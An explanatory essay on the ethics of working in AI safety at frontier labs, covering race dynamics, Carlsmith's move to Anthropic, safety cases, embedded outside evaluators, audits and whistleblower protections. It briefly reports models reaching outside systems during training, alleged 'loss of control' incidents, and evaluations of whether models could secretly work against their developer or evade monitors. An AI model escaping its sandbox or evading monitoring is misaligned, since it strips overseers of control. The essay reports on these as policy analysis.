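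Glover doesn't think it helps to ask the common question of what would happen if everyone did the same, and he draws on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. The scientist proposes only that biologists accept weapons work when someone equally qualified would otherwise do it. If they all followed that rule, there would be no more weapons research than before. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same can also lead to disaster. A state might disarm because it would be good if every state did, and then be the only one to do so.

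Glover finds a better answer in the side effects of taking the job:

- The scientist could do something more useful elsewhere. The other applicants may not care whether their work is useful, so the world probably loses less if one of them takes the post.
- If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly damage its reputation.
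- If he refuses, he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he accepts, he may come to despise himself, and people who have lost their self-respect find it harder to act well.

These reasons are weaker for an obscure scientist who has a large family and little chance of other work. If the side effects are not enough to count against taking the job, Glover thinks one should accept the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He considers an alternative that he names after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person may see a lie enter the world but will not help it. Glover admires people who live this way, but thinks they may keep themselves blameless at other people's expense. He also suggests that people should sometimes keep quiet about cases where the excuse holds. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a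 set of lecture notes on the paper, the worry is that people would use the excuse to rationalise terrible behaviour.

Few AI safety researchers are in the obscure scientist's position, because most can find other work. The excuse also assumes that the employer has a fixed number of posts. If an AI company would hire every good safety researcher it could find, a new recruit adds to the team instead of replacing someone, so she can't say that the company would have had the same help without her.

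### One person's job and one organisation's project

Glover's scientist claims that another employee would do the work anyway, while the defender of arms sales claims that another organisation would. Two invented cases show how one claim can be true without the other.

Suppose only one laboratory in the world can make a certain virus airborne, and fifty virologists want to work there. If one of them, Mara, turns down a job there, someone else will take it, but nobody will make the virus airborne if the laboratory closes. Joseph Rotblat was in roughly Mara's position when he left the Manhattan Project.

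Suppose five companies are developing the same kind of AI system, and one of them depends on Tom, whom it can't replace. If Tom leaves, his company will have to drop out, but the other four will carry on. His company can therefore say that someone else would build the system, even though Tom can't say that someone else would do his job.

"Someone else would do it anyway" is a weaker excuse for a company than for its employees. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company would replace an essential employee who left, and a 50% chance that a rival would build the technology if the company stopped. The employee then has a 5% chance of preventing the technology by leaving (10% × 50%), while the company has a 50% chance of preventing it by stopping.

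Both claims also leave out when the other person or organisation would do the work, and how carefully. If a rival would take two years longer, a company that stops gives everyone two more years to prepare. If the rival would be more reckless, the delay may not be worth it.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith relies on the claim about organisations but not the claim about individuals. In November 2025 he explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy to help write the document that sets out Claude's character. He thinks he is especially well suited to the job, and he doesn't argue that someone else would take it if he refused. If he is right, he is hard to replace, and he is more responsible for whatever good or harm he does in the job.

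He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Like Holden Karnofsky, he thinks a leading AI company is unusually well placed to do some useful things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than other companies would, and thinks the benefits outweigh its contribution to the race. But he is wary of any argument that depends on Anthropic doing these things even when they would cripple its business.

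Carlsmith doesn't think this settles whether to work there, because he judges his own job separately from the company. He reasons that joining an organisation by default strengthens whatever it is already doing, but a particular job can be an exception if it pushes in a better direction.

However, he believes no private company should be in a position to risk everyone's lives. In a "wiser, more prudent, and more coordinated world", he writes, nobody would allow Anthropic or any other company to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway, and he admits that people can misuse this argument, for example when they really just want to be part of the action. He would prefer coordination and enforcement that stopped everyone until they knew far more about how to build superintelligence safely.

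He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, but he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, whatever its rivals do, and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it publishes. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

Carlsmith also worries that people will take his move as an endorsement. He accepts that to some extent it is, because he feels more comfortable with Anthropic than with some of its competitors. He wrote the essay partly to show how far his approval goes. He says he is much more worried than the typical person at Anthropic about AI escaping human control, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation.

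An essay can only correct the impression of people who read it, and an official or a student may hear only that a well-known writer on AI risk has joined the company. George did not have this problem because his choice was private. Glover notes that most people's choices attract little interest, but that it could matter a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell broke with the majority. Among people who work on AI safety, Carlsmith is closer to Russell than to George. He has tried to stay free to criticise Anthropic by agreeing with the company that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there. If he can't write publicly as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

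### What his readers objected to

One reader thought Carlsmith had made a full case in his essay against working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were. The first reader also complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the companies, and thought he could do a lot of good by campaigning for an international treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat, or by making the case to academics.

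This criticism is partly unfair, because Carlsmith does discuss whether people should restrain the companies from outside. He replies that it would be unwise to rely on a very long pause, so someone must also learn how to make AI safe. He adds that people inside a company can help restrain the industry, for instance by revealing dangers. But he chooses not to explain how he compared the job with his own alternatives. That is a serious gap, since George's excuse can fail just because he has something better to do.

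Other readers asked about his willingness to support a halt and about his pay. He had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. He said he was unsure what kind of public support to require, but might still sign. He also planned to accept shares in Anthropic because he wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for himself and his family. The shares could lose value if the company put safety before profit, and he agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. Profiting from a project also gives someone an extra reason to believe that it would happen anyway.

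Readers also asked what would have to happen before Anthropic should drop out of the race. The essay doesn't name any conditions. Without such conditions, a company can stay in the race for as long as it has a rival.

### What happens when every company says it?

Suppose several companies are developing a dangerous technology. Each would rather that nobody built it, but carries on because it expects the others to. Each is right about its rivals, because they all reason the same way. None of them has a good reason to stop alone, although they could all stop together.

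A company that starts building a dangerous technology because it thinks others will build it anyway can cause the race it expected. Suppose each of three companies would stop if it thought there was at least a 60% chance that all its rivals would stop too. Each thinks that any one rival is 80% likely to stop, and treats their decisions as independent. The chance that both rivals stop is then 64%, so all three companies stop. Now a fourth company enters, because its founders think the technology is coming anyway and want to build it more carefully. If the others consider the newcomer 80% likely to stop as well, the chance that all three rivals stop falls to 51%, so nobody stops.

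Glover calls this kind of process a spiral. The number of people who do something affects how many others do it, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. He warns that we often can't tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow. It would therefore be hard to measure how much one careful company has added to a race, though it may still have added something.

In a note, Carlsmith considers the view that the AI race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. On some theories of rational choice, Anthropic should then stop, because it should act as it would want every company in the race to act. Carlsmith objects that this only makes sense if the others reason similarly, and some of them profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would race regardless.

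This is a good argument if such a rival exists and could build the technology soon. In the example above, one company certain to carry on would keep the others going, with or without the newcomer. The argument is weaker if the determined rival is far behind, because the leaders could then pause for a while without losing their lead. The leaders may also be wrong about their rival, as Rotblat found when he learned that Germany had given up on its bomb. Even if one rival would race regardless, the other companies still put pressure on each other, which some race models suggest can make them less careful.

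Safety researchers may produce a smaller spiral of their own. An automated review of the essay, quoted by one reader, suggested that worried researchers might all rationalise their way into the same companies. Carlsmith also worries that too many of the people who work on AI safety are already at Anthropic, which could encourage groupthink and make others less willing to criticise the company. He accepts that he is adding to the problem. One more recruit makes little difference, as each of Glover's bandits said about his bean, but the combined effect can be large.

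In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training, with the excuse that less careful developers might carry on. Any rivals that had believed the pledge now had less reason to expect Anthropic to stop, and so less reason to stop themselves. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause if particular rivals did the same, which would have protected it from falling behind them. A company that would refuse to make even that promise would presumably carry on even if its rivals stopped, so it can't blame them for its decision.

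## What would stop safety work from serving as cover?

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company could enforce it. A safety team is similarly weak if managers can overrule it in private. Companies, legislators and former employees have tried or proposed four remedies: giving someone the power to stop a project, letting outsiders watch it, requiring audits by law, and protecting staff who speak out or leave.

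### Safety cases and the power to stop

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. If a safety case is compulsory, the developer has to show that the project is safe enough before it can go ahead, whereas ordinarily anyone who wants to stop a project has to show that it is dangerous.

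Suppose a developer claims that a model won't break into other people's computers during training. The developer might argue that the training doesn't reward break-ins, that the model can't reach the internet, and that monitors would catch any attempt. Each part needs its own evidence, so a reviewer who finds a way for the model to reach the internet knows which part of the argument has failed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models could continue. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear reactors. Applying the requirement to training matters because some of the models that reached outside systems in 2026 did so before release.

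卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process is meant to work:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the computer systems contain the model, and how monitors would detect trouble.
2. Someone from outside the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
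3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically.

On paper, the veto is a real change to how OpenAI decides on releases. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations about them, and the company's leaders could reject its advice. By November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company can rewrite the process.

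Companies have already given themselves room to change such conditions. AINews quotes a clause in the 2025 framework that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic graded models by the safeguards they needed and promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards in May 2025, it had set out which abilities would require level 4 but not the detailed warning tests it had also promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The main list of changes for that revision did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up copy of the policy did.

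Karnofsky (2024) makes a case for letting companies revise their conditions. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he argues that companies should try out rough commitments and improve them, as they do with products, because waiting for mature research could take decades. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the open questions. This approach is reasonable for a new field, but it means nobody should treat today's condition as a promise about next year's models.

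An agreement between companies would be harder for one of them to change. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses a pact to pause development if a model crosses an agreed safety threshold. Felstead warns that companies may avoid such pacts for fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites people with knowledge of the matter who said Anthropic and OpenAI had this fear about a joint slowdown.

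Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI has since proposed that every developer show its safeguards are adequate before passing shared capability limits. The proposal does not define the first limit, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

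### Outside evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that they work inside AI companies instead, with "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators with that access could see how a company trained a model and what its managers knew when they decided to release it.

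Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares three of these arrangements, using the terms in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
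|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI without being caught | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Selected models, tests and safety-case documents |
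| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI also agreed that METR would look for bad behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would help its researchers monitor training. Thezvi welcomes all four projects but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messaging system, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already publicly promised, and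 he said nobody had a good answer.

Anthropic's terms are closer to the pledge, but only for METR. Reuters reports that evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

Outside reviewers have already found problems that insiders missed. METR and Redwood Research exposed several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a three-week test that took one employee from each organisation. Since October, METR has also published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In a pilot early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

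Evaluators can still miss a lot, partly because there are few of them. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. In his experience, two auditors of a large computer network find real flaws wherever they have time to look, but the rest of their report offers assurance that such a limited sample can't support.

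Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious flaw hidden in one of its systems, and evaluators examine a random tenth of those systems. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 47%. A minister who reads the clean report as an all-clear is far more confident than the evidence justifies. Evaluators can reduce this problem by looking where a flaw is most likely and by reporting what they left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, explains that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

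### Audits by promise and by law

The six signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 promised to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties.

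The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI said its agreements with the four evaluators supported its commitments under the accord (company post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But before he signed, Altman had made a stronger promise of employee-like access, and Thezvi points out that OpenAI cited the accord and not that promise. A company can retreat from its own promise and still appear compliant by citing a modest official standard.

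Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. The requirement will cover companies that would never have volunteered, and they can't drop it when a rival pulls ahead. It also gives staff who run the audited safety work an argument that managers have to take seriously. But the requirement starts late, and annual audits may be too infrequent. OpenAI replaced the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra within two months, so a yearly audit could describe models the company no longer sells. Audits would be more useful if they examined how a company makes decisions, because that changes less often.

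An audit's value also depends on the standard it applies. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own policy, the company can pass by writing an undemanding one. An audit without consequences may improve little besides the paperwork. In the worked example behind Gan's risk figures, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. The example uses a guess that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, which is not evidence that such a system would work. The system is also a much stronger measure than either the accord or an annual audit, because the government could refuse to let a company proceed.

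Governments can also act after something has gone wrong. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the July attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no evaluator could demand, though usually too late to prevent the harm.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI now wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements and will support state bills until Congress does. OpenAI's record on California's SB 1047 is a reason to judge that support by the bills it backs.

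### Can auditors provide cover too?

Critics of safety teams can make the same complaint about evaluators. A company that once pointed to its own researchers can now point to METR, which outsiders may find even more reassuring.

Evidence from another industry shows that the complaint can be justified. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

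The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. So the old audits had given polluters cover, but the remedy was to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

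Auditors face a similar conflict when they sell other services to the same client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. US law has since barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

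AI companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it free access to their models. METR therefore has less reason to please a company than Accenture does, but a company could still refuse to work with it again.

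The Gujarat reforms would be possible in AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or the planned standards body could assign the evaluators. Rechecking their work would be harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions, because nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn from tests how a model will behave in other settings. Even an honest and well-paid evaluator may therefore give a dangerous model a good report.

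### Freedom to speak and to leave

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a veto offers little protection if the company can fire and silence the person who holds it. When William Saunders resigned after three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, he discovered that the company asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they broke the terms. Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that some people stood to lose millions of dollars and that current staff did not know about the terms. He points out that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then pressed them into signing away the right to tell the public or the government why.

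OpenAI began to withdraw these terms in 2024, after they became public. That removed a large penalty for speaking, but current employees can still lose their jobs for it. After the October dismissals, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to contact him or outside organisations, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

California's 2025 AI safety law bars large developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal officials or a manager. It doesn't include outside evaluators among those recipients, so an employee who took evidence of one to METR might not be protected. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have protected whistleblowers, and Saunders considered that one of its most important parts, because a company can create a serious danger without breaking any existing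 law.

Shares also give staff the conflict of interest that Carlsmith acknowledged having. A company could pay the people who approve releases entirely in cash, or give the final decision to people who own no shares. Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2023, when it described a trust whose members hold no shares in the company and would eventually elect most of its board. Such a trust helps only if its members learn about a danger in time and are willing to act.

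Saunders wrote eight principles for people who work on advanced AI. He had asked himself what he would have done on the Manhattan Project, and wanted rules that would still help if his own judgement turned out to be wrong:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can for risky decisions, and at least involve people with no conflict of interest.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
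3. If you are racing, write down when you would stop and how.
4. Keep checking how close your rivals really are.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try alternatives, such as negotiation.
7. Don't give power to people or institutions that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

For the second principle, he suggests that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not justify a risky decision, because the estimates could easily be wrong, but that benefits ten times the costs might. He also ranks kinds of evidence. A safety case backed by tests and broadly accepted by scientists ranks near the top. Fixing one bad behaviour without understanding its cause ranks much lower, because nobody then knows how many similar faults remain. An argument that no independent person has examined is almost at the bottom,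 just above people's general impressions.

The eighth principle has a drawback. Saunders thinks the safest default for someone who is being denied information or ignored is to leave. But he reports that many or all of the people who had spoken up at OpenAI against releasing critically dangerous systems had left by the time he wrote. If everyone with high standards follows his advice, a company may keep its safety team but lose the people most likely to object. Leaving does more good if they go on to work for a government or an evaluator, as Saunders urges, because these organisations also need people who understand the technology.

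Written rules may fail if staff don't believe in them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that the industry has to change its culture as well as its rules. Thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to get around a rule usually can.

### Questions to ask about a safety job

Someone considering a job at a virus laboratory or an AI company can ask about most of this before accepting it. A specific example is a better answer than a description of the policy.

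- Has the team ever stopped or delayed something the organisation wanted to do, and what did that cost?
- Who can overrule the team, and does anyone outside the organisation find out when that happens?
- Can the team publish a finding that embarrasses the organisation? Has it done so, and what did managers remove first?
- May staff talk to outside evaluators and officials without permission? At OpenAI, a new recruit should ask for the rule in writing.
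- What do people have to sign when they leave, and can the organisation take back shares they have already earned?
- Under what conditions would the organisation halt its work, and how have those conditions changed over the past two years?
- Does the organisation mention the team when it recruits, raises money or lobbies against regulation? If so, do its claims match what the team has actually achieved?
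- What would make you resign? It is easier to answer this honestly before the first payday, and a friend outside the organisation can keep a copy of the answer.
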